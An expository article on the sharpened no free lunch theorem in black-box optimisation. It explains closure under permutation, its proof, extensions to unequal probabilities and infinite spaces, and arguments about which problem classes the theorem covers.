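# The sharpened no free lunch theorem and closure under permutation

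## Black-box search and the two no free lunch theorems

The no free lunch theorems are results in the mathematics of optimisation about black-box search methods, which learn about a problem only by trying candidate solutions and looking at their scores. The theorems give conditions under which all such methods, including random guessing without repeats, have the same average performance. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known one in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), which shows that no search method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. The name refers to the fact that a method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on the rest. In 2001 Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley published a sharpened theorem, which identifies exactly the sets of problems over which all methods have the same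 average performance.

### The search model

Whitley and Watson's *Complexity Theory and the No Free Lunch Theorem* gives the example of a paper mill that can vary the temperature and pressure of its process. Each pair of settings produces paper at a certain cost. If the mill has no formula for the cost, it can find a cheap pair only by running the process at one pair after another and noting what the paper costs. If each setting is controlled by a dial that moves in steps of 0.01 from 0.00 to 99.99, there are 10,000 positions per dial and 100 million possible pairs.

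The theorems assume a finite set X of points, the search space, and a finite set Y of values. An objective function f gives each point in X a value in Y, and the searcher learns the value of a point only by evaluating it, hence the term black-box search. With |X| points and |Y| values, there are |Y| to the power |X| possible objective functions, a finite but usually enormous number. Wolpert and Macready point out that assuming finite sets does not restrict search on a digital computer, which stores even a "real" number in 32 or 64 bits.

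A search algorithm is a procedure that takes the points visited so far, together with their values, and picks a point it has not visited yet. Visiting the points of X in alphabetical order is a search algorithm, and so is fitting an elaborate statistical model after every evaluation to choose the next point, because the theory counts evaluations and ignores the computation between them. Since the choice can depend on the values seen, there are many more algorithms than ways of ordering the points. If X has four points and each can have the value 0 or 1, there are four choices for the first point, three for the second after each of the two possible first values, and two for the third after each of the four possible pairs of values. This gives 4 × 3² × 2⁴ = 576 algorithms, compared with 24 fixed orders.

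Most search programs in use revisit points they have already tried. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations, because the amount of revisiting depends on both the algorithm and the problem and would complicate the comparison. Igel notes in *No Free Lunch Theorems* that a look-up table of old points turns any program into a non-repeating one, but this takes memory. Radcliffe and Surry (1995), in *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms*, objected that Wolpert and Macready treated the issue as a trivial technicality. Because programs do revisit points, and checking each new point against the whole record takes time, there is room to improve them without knowing anything about the problem.

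Randomised algorithms need no separate treatment, because running one is equivalent to choosing a deterministic algorithm at random and running it. Its expected performance is therefore an average over deterministic algorithms. The model excludes methods that use the problem's internal structure. Wolpert and Macready give the example of branch and bound, which relies on evaluating partial solutions.

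An algorithm's performance vector is the list of values it obtains from a function, in the order it obtains them. V(f, m, a) denotes the first m values that algorithm a obtains from f. A performance measure c is any rule that scores an algorithm using only its performance vectors. Examples include the lowest value among the first m and the number of evaluations needed to get below some threshold. Wall-clock time is not a performance measure in this sense, because the vector does not record it.

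### The 1997 theorem

Take any two search algorithms a and b, any number of steps m and any performance measure c. Wolpert and Macready's theorem implies that, for every score k, the number of objective functions on which a scores k equals the number on which b scores k. Igel writes this as an equality of sums:

Σ δ(k, c(V(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(V(f, m, b)))

Both sums run over all objective functions f from X to Y. The symbol δ is 1 when its two entries are equal and 0 otherwise, so each side is a count of functions. If the counts agree for every score, then so do the average, the variance and every other statistic of the scores.

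Two points, p and q, and two values, 0 and 1, are enough to show this. There are four functions from the points to the values, and only two algorithms, because one point remains after the first evaluation.

| f(p), f(q) | Vector when p comes first | Vector when q comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

When searching for a 1, starting at q is better on the second function and starting at p is better on the third. But each algorithm's column contains the same four vectors, and a performance measure depends only on the vectors. The two algorithms therefore have the same average performance over all four functions, whichever measure is used.

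With three points, an algorithm can choose its next point based on the values it has seen. Suppose it starts at point 1, then goes to point 2 after a 0 and to point 3 after a 1. Over the eight functions from three points to {0,1}, it produces each of the eight possible vectors of values exactly once, just as a fixed order does, so it gains no advantage over these eight functions as a whole.

Algorithms with equal averages can still perform differently on individual functions. Radcliffe and Surry compared three fixed orders on these same eight functions. A visits the points in the order 1, 2, 3, B in the order 2, 3, 1, and C in the order 3, 1, 2. Each needs twelve evaluations in total to reach the minimum of all eight functions. B is faster than A on three functions and slower on two, and the same counts hold for C against B and for A against C. These differences are compatible with the theorem,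 which concerns the whole collection of vectors, regardless of which function produced which vector.

Contrary to intuition, the theorem implies that, over all functions, hill climbing, which always moves to a better neighbouring point, is no better than hill descending at finding a maximum. According to Whitley and Watson, many researchers dismissed the result because the set of all functions consists mostly of patternless tables of values and so does not represent real problems. Others, they write, took it as confirmation that good search methods have to draw on knowledge of the application.

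Both reactions are partly right, but neither settles what happens on the smaller sets of functions that people care about. The mill, for example, needs an algorithm for the costs of making paper. An algorithm could beat its rivals on every problem anyone will ever meet and lose the whole advantage on functions nobody will ever meet, and the 1997 theorem would still hold. All algorithms might also perform equally on average over some much smaller set, perhaps a useful one, but the theorem gives no way to tell which sets have this property.

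### Closure under permutation

A permutation π of the set of points X turns an objective function f into the function f∘π, whose value at x is f(π(x)). The new function takes each value as often as f does, but possibly at different points. A set F of functions is closed under permutation if, for every f in F and every permutation π of X, f∘π also belongs to F.

Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, illustrate closure under permutation with the sixteen functions from four points to {0,1}. Each function can be written as its string of values, so 1000 has a 1 at the first point and 0 elsewhere. The four functions with a single 1, namely 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, form a closed set, because moving the 1 to a different point always gives another of the four. If 1100 is added, the set is no longer closed, because it lacks the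 other five rearrangements of 1100, which are 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. Adding those five restores closure and brings the set to ten functions.

Adding the constant function 0000 to the original four functions would leave the set closed under permutation, because permuting the points doesn't change it. A set containing a single function is closed if and only if that function is constant. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) gives the set containing only 1000 as an example of a set that is not closed. Swapping the first two points yields 0100, which the set doesn't contain.

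A function's permutation class is the set of all functions you can get by reshuffling its values. The sixteen functions fall into five classes according to how many 1s they have, with 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 members. A closed set that contains one member of a class contains them all, so every closed set is a union of classes.

### The 2001 theorem

Let F be a set of objective functions, each equally likely to be the one searched. The sharpened theorem states that all search algorithms have the same average performance over F, on every performance measure, if and only if F is closed under permutation. Its equation is the one from 1997, but with sums only over F. The older theorem is a special case because the set of all functions from X to Y is closed under permutation.

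The theorem assumes that every function in the set is equally likely. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions...*, therefore treats a no-free-lunch result as a property of a set together with its probabilities. A set closed under permutation loses this property if one of its functions is more likely than that function's permutations.

The four-point functions illustrate both directions of the "if and only if". Suppose the aim is to find a 1, and one algorithm visits the points from first to last while another visits them from last to first. The table gives the average number of evaluations each needs.

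| Set of functions | First to last | Last to first |
|---|---|---|
| The four with a single 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Those four and 1100 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Those four and all six with two 1s | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The figure of 2.5 holds for all 576 algorithms and follows from a formula given by Igel and Toussaint. Averaged over all functions with exactly n desirable points, every algorithm needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations to find one of them. The second row includes 1100 without its other permutations, which favours algorithms that start at the near end. The third row adds those permutations, and they cancel the advantage.

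When a set is not closed, the theorem guarantees only that some pair of algorithms differs on some performance measure. Other pairs may perform identically, and the difference may be small. On the five functions of the second row, for example, visiting the points in the order 2, 1, 3, 4 takes 2.2 evaluations on average, the same as the order 1, 2, 3, 4, because swapping the first two points maps this set onto itself.

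Sroka ran a larger comparison by computer, testing all 24 fixed orders on all sixteen functions and recording how soon each order first reached the minimum. The results necessarily agreed with the theorem. Sroka then built two more benchmarks from sums and differences of the same sixteen functions, and on these some orders consistently did better than others. The size of such gaps depends on the benchmark and the measure, so the experiment reveals little about search in general, but it shows that a benchmark built from a closed set can easily lose the symmetry.

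The sharpened theorem shows that a no-free-lunch result can hold for a small set of functions, whereas the 1997 theorem averages over all of them. Whitley and Watson give a set of three functions on three points, with the values 0, 0, 3 in each possible arrangement. These are needle-in-a-haystack functions, on which every point has the same value except one. On a million points there are only a million such functions with the same two values, a vanishing fraction of all functions on those points, yet no algorithm finds the needle faster on average than any other. The objection that the 1997 theorem averages over too many functions does not apply to sets this small.

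Conversely, a set that is not closed under permutation cannot have a no-free-lunch result under equal weighting, however large the set is. Removing a single non-constant function from the set of all functions is enough to make the averages of two algorithms differ on some measure, though the difference may be minute. Anyone who claims that all algorithms are equal on a class of practical problems therefore first has to show that the class is closed.

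### Where the theorem came from

Greg Rawlins disputed the suggestion that genetic algorithms, which are search programs modelled on natural selection, can optimise anything. In the preface to the proceedings of a 1991 workshop on these algorithms, Rawlins wrote that a universal method would do "no better than random search" when judged across every possible function. Rawlins gave no rigorous proof, but Wolpert and Macready supplied one, first in a 1995 technical report and then in the 1997 article.

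Radcliffe and Surry studied encodings, the ways a program represents candidate solutions. They proved that non-repeating algorithms perform equally over any set of encodings closed under permutation, and derived the no free lunch theorem as a corollary. Permuting the encoding of a problem has the same effect as reshuffling the values of its objective function, so their 1995 result already contained much of the "if" half of the sharpened theorem, stated in terms of encodings.

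Whitley studied permutations directly, first with colleagues in 1997 and then in "Functions as Permutations" (2000). If a function on three points takes three different values, the values can be arranged in six ways and an algorithm can encounter them in six orders, and in both cases these are the permutations of the three values. This correspondence gave a no-free-lunch result over the permutations of a single function. Schumacher's dissertation *Black box search* (2000), which Vose supervised at the University of Tennessee, then extended the theorem to sets smaller than the set of all functions. Rowe, Vose and Wright describe this work in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (2009) as an extension of Radcliffe and Surry's results.

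"The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length", by Schumacher, Vose and Whitley, appeared at the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference (GECCO) in 2001. The *Publications* list of Whitley's GENITOR Research Group places it on pages 565 to 570 of the proceedings. Streeter cites the dissertation for the sharpened theorem, while Whitley and Watson cite the 2001 paper for the proofs. Whitley and Watson also consider the full "if and only if" much stronger than the observation that algorithms perform equally over the reshufflings of a function.

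## Why closure under permutation is the exact condition

Rowe and colleagues derive the sharpened theorem from three facts about full performance vectors, which come from runs that visit every point. Their proofs cover search spaces of any size, but on a finite space each fact takes only a few lines to prove. V(f, a) denotes the full vector that algorithm a obtains from function f.

### Three facts about full performance vectors

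No algorithm obtains the same full vector from two different functions. Suppose an algorithm a obtains the same full vector from f and g. Its first point is the same in both runs because it hasn't evaluated anything yet, and by assumption it gets the same value there. It then has the same information in both runs, so it chooses the same second point and again gets the same value. Repeating this step for every point shows that f and g are the same function. Rowe and colleagues call this the uniqueness theorem.

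The completeness theorem states that, for any algorithm and any list of |X| values from Y, some function produces that list. To construct the function, we run the algorithm and assign the first value on the list to the first point it picks. We give the algorithm that value, assign the second value to the next point it picks, and continue until every point has a value. The algorithm never revisits a point, so no assignment conflicts with an earlier one. For example, an algorithm on three points might start at point 1, then go to point 2 after a 0 and to point 3 after a 1. To make it produce 1, 0, 1, we set f(1) = 1, which sends it to point 3, then f(3) = 0, and finally f(2) = 1.

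By the duality theorem, running an algorithm a on the reshuffled function f∘π gives the same vector as running a relabelled algorithm a_π on f, that is, V(f∘π, a) = V(f, a_π). Similarly, swapping the contents of two boxes and opening the left one has the same result as opening the right one without swapping. The relabelled algorithm visits π(x) whenever a would visit x. If a starts at x, it finds the value f(π(x)), and a_π finds the same value at π(x). Since a_π treats this value as if it had been found at x, its next choice again corresponds to a's, and the two runs match at every step.

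### The proof in both directions

Suppose F is closed under permutation, and let a and b be any two algorithms. Take any f in F and let v be the vector that a obtains from it. By completeness, b obtains v from some function h. Since v lists all the values of f and all the values of h, the two functions take each value equally often, so h is a reshuffling of f. F is closed, so it contains h. Therefore b obtains on F every vector that a obtains on F, and the same argument works with a and b exchanged. By uniqueness, neither algorithm obtains any vector twice.

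So both algorithms collect the same vectors, once each. A performance measure depends only on the vectors, so it gives both algorithms the same scores equally often. This includes measures that use only the first m entries, because the full vector determines them.

Now suppose F is not closed. It then contains a function f but lacks a reshuffling g = f∘π. Let a be any algorithm and v the vector it obtains from f, and let b be the relabelled algorithm that visits π⁻¹(x) whenever a would visit x. By duality, b obtains v from g, because the relabelling cancels the reshuffling. By uniqueness, b obtains v from no other function, and since g is not in F, b never obtains v on F. Under the performance measure that scores 1 for v and 0 for every other vector, a averages 1/|F| over F and b averages 0.

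The argument works for any starting algorithm a. Igel and Toussaint choose one that visits points in a fixed order, which means b does too. Two algorithms that ignore every value they see are therefore enough to show that a set is not closed under permutation.

### A needle on three points

On three points, the needle-in-a-haystack functions 100, 010 and 001 form a permutation class. Two fixed orders obtain these vectors from them:

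| Function | Vector from order 1, 2, 3 | Vector from order 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 010 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 001 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

Both columns contain the same three vectors. Each order finds the needle once at the first step, once at the second and once at the third, so it takes 2 evaluations on average. The same is true of every other algorithm, because every evaluation before the needle returns zero and the algorithm in effect follows a fixed order.

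Deleting 001 removes the bottom row. The order 1, 2, 3 now needs 1 evaluation for 100 and 2 for 010, an average of 1.5. The order 3, 1, 2 needs 2 and 3 evaluations, an average of 2.5, because its first evaluation returns 0 for both functions. The vector 1, 0, 0 corresponds to v in the proof. The order 1, 2, 3 obtains it from 100, but the order 3, 1, 2 could have obtained it only from the deleted function, 001.

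The average of 2 on the full class agrees with the formula (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) for the mean time to find one of n targets, with |X| = 3 and n = 1. The set of all functions with n targets is closed under permutation, so we only need to calculate the time for one fixed order. Along that order, the targets divide the other |X| − n points into n + 1 groups, some possibly empty. Averaged over all arrangements, each group has (|X| − n)/(n + 1) points. The search evaluates every point in the first group and then the first target, which takes (|X| − n)/(n + 1) + 1 = (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations on average. With ten targets among a million points, every algorithm needs about 90,909 evaluations on average.

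### Unequal probabilities

The sharpened theorem treats all functions in F as equally likely. Igel and Toussaint and, independently, Streeter removed this assumption. Let p(f) be the probability that the searcher faces the function f. A no-free-lunch result holds if and only if p(f) = p(g) whenever g is a reshuffling of f. One permutation class can still have far more total probability than another.

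Suppose that the three functions with a single 1 have probability 0.3 each, and the three functions with two 1s have probability 1/30 each. By the formula, every algorithm needs an average of 2 evaluations to find a 1 in the first class and 4/3 in the second. The overall average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4/3, or about 1.93, for every algorithm. If the probabilities within a class are unequal, algorithms no longer all have the same average. For example, if only the functions with a single 1 can occur, and 100 has probability 1/2 while 010 and 001 have 1/4 each, searching in the order 1, 2, 3 takes 1.75 evaluations on average and searching in the order 3, 2, 1 takes 2.25.

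To prove that equal weights within classes are sufficient, Igel and Toussaint split the average into a sum over permutation classes. Each class is closed and its members have equal weight, so by the sharpened theorem it contributes the same amount for every algorithm. To prove that equal weights are necessary, they take two functions f and g = f∘π with different probabilities. As above, they use two fixed orders and a measure that equals 1 for a single vector and 0 for all others. One order produces that vector only on f, so its average is p(f). The other produces it only on g, so its average is p(g), which differs from p(f). The theorem for sets is the special case in which functions outside F have probability zero and those inside have probability 1/|F|.

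Igel and Toussaint contrast their condition with an older result by English, who showed that all algorithms perform equally well when the values at different points are independent and have the same distribution. The needle functions don't meet this stricter condition, since finding the needle at one point rules it out everywhere else, but all algorithms still perform equally well on them. According to Rowe and colleagues, results in Radcliffe and Surry's paper and in Schumacher's dissertation already implied that equal weights within classes are sufficient, although neither Radcliffe and Surry nor Schumacher pointed this out. Rowe and colleagues also credit the dissertation with the converse.

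Streeter's version of the theorem also covers infinite collections of functions, provided that each function has a finite search space and the scores are bounded. An infinite collection cannot have a uniform distribution, so the assumption that all functions are equally likely cannot justify a no-free-lunch result there. For the result to hold, a function's probability would have to depend only on its search space and how often it takes each value, and Streeter asks what reason there could be to expect that of the real world.

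### What a searcher can learn

Streeter also gives an equivalent condition in terms of learning. Let S be the points visited so far, together with their values. A no-free-lunch result holds if and only if, for every possible S and every value y, the probability that f(x) = y given S is the same for every unvisited point x. Observations may change what the searcher expects at the remaining points, but the change is the same for all of them, so the searcher never learns where to look next. With the three needle functions, observing a 0 at point 1 raises the probability of a 1 from 1/3 to 1/2 at both point 2 and point 3. If 001 is removed from the set, the same observation makes it certain that the needle is at point 2.

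If the condition holds, the choice of the next point never affects the probability of obtaining any particular value. By induction on the number of steps, no choice affects the probability of obtaining any particular vector of values, so all algorithms perform equally well. If the condition fails for some S, some value y and two unvisited points, Streeter constructs two algorithms that both begin by visiting the points in S. If they find exactly the values in S, each visits a different one of the two unvisited points next. Otherwise they behave identically. One algorithm is more likely to obtain the values in S followed by y, so the two perform differently on some measure.

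The condition has to hold at every stage of the search, not just at the start. For example, with the functions 012, 120 and 201 on three points, each value is equally likely at each point before the first evaluation, and all six fixed orders need 2 evaluations on average to find the value 2. But the first value identifies the function, so an algorithm that uses it can find the value 2 by the second evaluation at the latest, and needs only 5/3 evaluations on average.

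Streeter points out that, under this condition, two candidates in a genetic algorithm that share 98% of their genetic material would be no more likely to have similar scores than two that share 2%. Streeter also imagines sampling a thousand strings from each of two families of 32-bit strings. The strings in each family share certain bits, and the sampled scores average 0.7 for one family and 0.3 for the other. Someone who accepts the condition must regard the gap as an extreme coincidence and has no reason to bet that the next string from the better family will beat the next one from the worse. Streeter argues that such bets are sensible on many interesting problems, so anyone who would take them has grounds for ignoring no free lunch.

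### How little the converse guarantees

For a set that is not closed, the theorem guarantees only that some pair of algorithms differs on some measure. The measure used in the proof rewards one particular list of values, which is rarely a practical goal, and algorithms may still perform equally on more ordinary measures. For example, the set 100, 010, 002 is not closed, but every algorithm needs 2 evaluations on average to find the nonzero value, because it obtains only zeros until then. Algorithms differ only on measures that depend on the size of that value. The first value they obtain averages 2/3 if they start at point 3 and 1/3 if they start anywhere else.

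Streeter acknowledges that even if a set of functions is not closed under permutation, it does not follow that any algorithm outperforms random or exhaustive search on a measure people would use. A partial answer is that visiting the points in random order performs exactly as well as the average of all fixed orders, so if two fixed orders perform differently on a measure, some fixed order must beat random search on it. On the needle functions without 001, the order 1, 2, 3 takes 1.5 evaluations on average, while random search takes 2. However, choosing that order requires knowing which function is missing, and the theorem does not provide that information.

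Müller (2025), in *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions*, applies the theorem with this limitation in mind. The paper studies functions of many variables that are sums of terms involving only two variables each. Müller shows that this set of functions is not closed under permutation by giving one such function on six binary variables and a permutation of its 64 points that produces a function outside the set. Müller calls the resulting guarantee "rather weak" but useful as a sanity check, since looking for good algorithms for these functions would be pointless if all algorithms performed equally well.

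Particular algorithms can also tie on a set that is not closed under permutation. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) reviews two theorems about such ties. Whitley and Rowe showed that any selection of algorithms ties on certain sets that can be much smaller than a permutation class, and Joyce and Herrmann found still smaller sets by also limiting the performance measures. In McDermott's view, these refinements have no stronger practical implications than the sharpened theorem. They guarantee that random search beats a given algorithm on some functions, which was already known, but they don't guarantee that those functions interest anyone.

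### Randomised and revisiting algorithms

The theorem also covers randomised algorithms, because their expected performance is an average over deterministic ones, but it does not cover algorithms that revisit points. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, treat a second visit to a point as a first visit to a copy of it. If an algorithm visits point 1 twice in the needle example, it is equivalent to a non-repeating algorithm on four points, the last of which is a copy of point 1. The functions become 1001, 0100 and 0010, which are not a closed set because the copy always has the same value as the original. Revisiting algorithms can therefore differ in average performance even if the original set is closed. For example, sampling the three points at random with replacement takes 3 evaluations on average to find the needle instead of 2. The same problem arises when a program can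 represent one solution by several codes, since a search that never repeats a code may still repeat a solution.

Marshall and Hinton also compare revisiting search with enumeration, which visits every point once. They consider measures that depend only on the distinct values found and never get worse as more are added. On any such measure, for any set of functions and any probabilities, a random enumeration does at least as well on average as a random revisiting algorithm, because it visits more distinct points in the same number of steps. They therefore recommend random enumeration as a benchmark. A revisiting algorithm that suits its problem can still beat enumeration, since the result only concerns algorithms picked at random.

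### Infinite search spaces

Many optimisation problems have continuous variables, and researchers disagreed about whether the theorem extends to them. Auger and Teytaud (2007), in *Continuous lunches are free!*, concluded that it does not. They replaced the average over finitely many functions with a probability distribution over functions on an infinite space. They found no version of the theorem that holds on a continuous space. On a countably infinite space, such as the whole numbers, the natural extension of the theorem also failed, but all algorithms still performed equally well under some non-trivial distributions.

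Rowe and colleagues attribute this failure to the use of probability. Their own theorem compares sets of performance vectors and holds for search spaces of any size. On an infinite space, however, an algorithm can take infinitely many steps and still have points left to visit. On the positive integers, for example, it might visit all the odd numbers before starting on the even ones. Rowe and colleagues therefore restrict the theorem to algorithms whose runs are never longer than the size of the space requires. These algorithms all perform equally well on a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. If a performance measure uses only finitely many evaluations, all algorithms tie on a closed set, even without the restriction.

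Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, explained how both results can be correct. Auger and Teytaud consider only measurable functions, meaning those for which probability theory can assign a size to the set of points where the function exceeds any given threshold. Vose proved that if a set of measurable functions on the interval from 0 to 1 is closed under permutation, every function in it is constant except on a set of size zero. If a function is above a threshold on one part of the interval and below it on another, and both parts have nonzero size, some permutation moves the high values onto a set too irregular to be assigned a size. The permuted function is then not measurable. Vose calls measurability an artificial constraint, but functions that arise in practical optimisation satisfy it, so Auger and Teytaud's conclusion stands for them.

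Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014), in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*, had reached a similar conclusion using probability. They found a gap in the proof of Auger and Teytaud's theorem but confirmed the theorem itself. They also gave two cases on a continuous space in which all algorithms perform equally well. In one, the values at different points are independent draws from the same distribution. In the other, the function is a constant chosen at random. Independent draws are a poor model of a search problem. If they come from a normal distribution, for instance, almost every function is unbounded and has no minimum. Once Alabert and colleagues require measurability and finite variance, only essentially constant functions remain.

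## Which sets of problems are closed under permutation

Two functions are in the same permutation class exactly when each value occurs the same number of times in both. A closed set is a union of such classes, so membership can depend only on how often a function takes each value, not where. For example, the functions with exactly ten 1s form a closed set, but the functions on a row of points that never decrease from left to right do not, because reshuffling the values of a rising function can make it fall somewhere.

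### Counting the closed sets

Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, used this fact to count the closed sets. A function's histogram records how many points have each value. There are

H = (|X| + |Y| − 1)! / (|X|! (|Y| − 1)!)

possible histograms, each corresponding to one permutation class. A closed set contains either all of a class or none of it, so there are 2^H − 1 non-empty closed sets.

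| Points | Values | Permutation classes | Closed sets | All non-empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 255 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 31 | 65,535 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 | 32,767 | about 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 511 | about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |

With four points and two values, about 0.05% of the sets are closed. With eight points, the share is about one in 10⁷⁴. Igel and Toussaint concluded that the theorem almost certainly does not apply to a subset of the possible functions if that subset is chosen at random.

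Whitley and Watson object that any particular set is extremely unlikely under such a count, including any set of real applications. A given set of functions on eight points has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷ whether or not it is closed, and nobody chooses problems by drawing sets at random. Igel and Toussaint acknowledge that the absolute number of closed sets grows rapidly with the number of points and values, and that the sets that matter in practice might be closed.

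### Constraints on neighbouring points

Igel and Toussaint's second argument avoids this objection because it applies to particular sets. Suppose that only some pairs of points are neighbours, such as adjacent settings of a dial or strings of bits that differ in one place. A permutation can move any two points next to each other, so a set of functions is unlikely to be closed if its definition refers to neighbours.

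One such constraint limits steepness, the largest difference in value between two neighbouring points. Let d be the largest difference between the highest and lowest values of any function in the set. If every function's steepness is less than d, the set is not closed, because a function whose highest and lowest values differ by d can be reshuffled to put those values at neighbouring points. The resulting function has steepness d, so it is outside the set. For example, on four points in a row, the function 0, 1, 2, 3 has steepness 1, but its reshuffling 0, 3, 1, 2 has steepness 3.

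The paper mill's set of problems is not closed under permutation if one step of the temperature dial never changes the cost by the full difference between the cheapest and most expensive paper. Adding a few exceptionally steep functions would not make the set closed, because a closed set must contain every reshuffling of every member.

The same argument works for a limit on the number of local minima, points with a strictly lower value than all their neighbours. On strings of n bits, where neighbours differ in one bit, a function can have up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ local minima. The parity function, whose value depends on whether the number of 1s in the string is even or odd, reaches this maximum. A function that returns the first bit has no local minima, but both functions take the values 0 and 1 equally often, so it is a reshuffling of parity. A set that contains the first-bit function and excludes functions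 with the maximum number of minima is therefore not closed.

Some standard problem classes are not closed under permutation. In MAX-2-SAT, the task is to choose truth values for a list of variables that satisfy as many two-variable conditions as possible. Sroka cites McDermott's result that this class is not closed for three variables, because one of its functions has a reshuffling that doesn't correspond to any MAX-2-SAT problem.

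### Description length

The description length of a function, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant. Most functions have no description much shorter than a full table of their values, but short programs can compute the functions that people optimise.

Whitley and Watson make this precise for a function with N points and N different values. Its permutation class has N! members, and identifying one takes about log₂ N! bits on average, which is on the order of N log N. For 1,024 points, this is about 8,770 bits. A no-free-lunch result over such a class therefore covers mostly functions with very long descriptions.

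The needle-in-a-haystack functions form a closed set in which every function has a short description. A program for one of them needs only the position of the needle, which takes 10 bits when there are 1,024 points, and a fixed number of further bits. Compressibility alone therefore does not exempt a set from the theorem. Whitley and Watson conjecture that closed sets of compressible functions carry little information. The size of the classes supports this, since a class can have few members only if each of its functions has a single value at nearly every point.

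Streeter considered the set of all functions whose description length is at most k bits. At most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs are that short, so the set has at most that many functions. Suppose it contains a function h whose permutation class has G members, where G is larger than 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. The set is then too small to contain the whole class, so it lacks at least one permutation of h and is not closed. The argument works for every k that is at least the description length of h and less than log₂(G + 1) − 1.

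To cover as many limits as possible, h should have a short program and a large permutation class. Streeter uses the remainder of x after division by |Y|, which needs only one line of code. This function cycles through the values, so it takes each about equally often, which makes the class as large as possible. With 32-byte inputs and 1-byte values, the no-free-lunch result fails for every limit between a few tens of bytes and about 9.26 × 10⁷⁷ bits. A complete table of values for such a function has 2²⁵⁶ entries of 8 bits, which is also about 9.26 × 10⁷⁷ bits, so the result fails for almost every limit that excludes any functions. By comparison, Streeter estimates that the code for a typical objective function takes tens of megabytes.

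The bound applies to the set of all functions up to the limit. A subset of these functions, such as the needle functions, may still be closed under permutation.

Whitley and Watson use a similar counting argument for NP-complete problems, the hardest of the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Instances of these problems have short descriptions compared with their search spaces, so there are too few instances to include all N! reshufflings of a function with distinct values. Whitley and Watson also argue that a no-free-lunch result over an NP-complete problem would prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that no fast algorithm solves all instances of the problem. This argument is doubtful, because the theorem covers only black-box search, and a fast algorithm could use the problem's formula instead.

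### Search under the universal prior

A length limit gives all functions below it the same probability. The universal prior instead gives each function f a probability proportional to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its description length, so each additional bit halves the probability. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, defend this prior as the natural choice if some unknown program generated the function. Choosing each bit of a program by coin flip produces approximately this distribution.

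When functions can have different probabilities, a no-free-lunch result requires each function to be as likely as its reshufflings. The universal prior violates this condition on large search spaces. The function with its needle at the first point has a description of some fixed length, however large the space is. But there are too few short programs to describe all |X| possible positions, so at least one needle function has a description of at least log₂|X| − 1 bits. Once the space is large enough, this function is less likely than the one with its needle at the first point, although each is a reshuffling of the other. Streeter had already proved a similar result under more technical conditions. Everitt and colleagues also proved that, on large enough spaces, algorithms differ in the average number of evaluations they need to find the maximum, a measure people care about.

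They then proved that the advantage is limited. For every computable algorithm a, there is a constant c > 0 such that a needs at least c|X| evaluations on average to find the maximum. The proof uses a program that simulates a on every possible function and outputs one on which a finds the maximum last, after |X| evaluations. This program consists of a's code and a fixed number of further bits, so the function it outputs has a short description, and the function's probability stays above a fixed level however large the space becomes.

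A second proof also covers algorithms that no computer could run. The universal prior gives each needle function a probability of at least some constant divided by |X|. Every algorithm needs (|X| + 1)/2 evaluations on average over the needle functions, so its average under the prior also grows in proportion to |X|.

Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into these bounds, because the constants may be tiny. For an algorithm with a 100-bit description, c is of the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound can still be large when the search space is very large. With Streeter's 32-byte inputs, the average is at least about 10⁴⁷ evaluations. But a few very hard functions can account for an average of that size, so an algorithm could still find the maximum quickly in nearly all cases. The bound also allows large differences between algorithms. Everitt and colleagues conclude that simplicity is not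 enough to make a function easy to optimise, and that a different criterion is needed.

### The almost no free lunch theorem

Droste, Jansen and Wegener argued in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* that no-free-lunch results cannot hold in realistic settings that limit the complexity of the functions. But they proved an "almost no free lunch" theorem, which shows that any search method that works well on one function works badly on many related functions, some of them simple.

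In the lecture slides *CS4618 Artificial Intelligence I*, Jansen (2012) states the theorem for a function f that gives each string of n bits a value from 0 to N − 1. Any randomised search algorithm has a probability of at most 2^(−n/3) of finding the optimum within 2^(n/3) evaluations on at least N^(2^(n/3) − 1) functions. Whitley and Watson add that each of these functions differs from f on at most 2^(n/3) strings.

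These numbers come from a counting argument. Take n = 60 and divide the 2⁶⁰ strings into 2⁴⁰ blocks of 2²⁰ strings each. In 2²⁰ evaluations, about a million, the algorithm can enter at most 2²⁰ blocks. So when it searches f, there is some block that it enters with a probability of at most 2²⁰/2⁴⁰, about one in a million. Give one string in that block the new best value N. Until the algorithm enters the block, it gets the same values as it does on f, so it is no more likely to enter the block. The other 2²⁰ − 1 strings in the block can have any of the N old values, which gives the number of functions in the theorem.

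Many of these functions are almost as simple as f. Changing f's value at a single string is enough, and nearly any string will do, because the algorithm can visit only a tiny fraction of them. Specifying which string adds only about n bits to the description of f. The theorem therefore applies to short, quickly computed functions too, and Whitley and Watson suggest that it could affect even algorithms designed for a specific class of problems.

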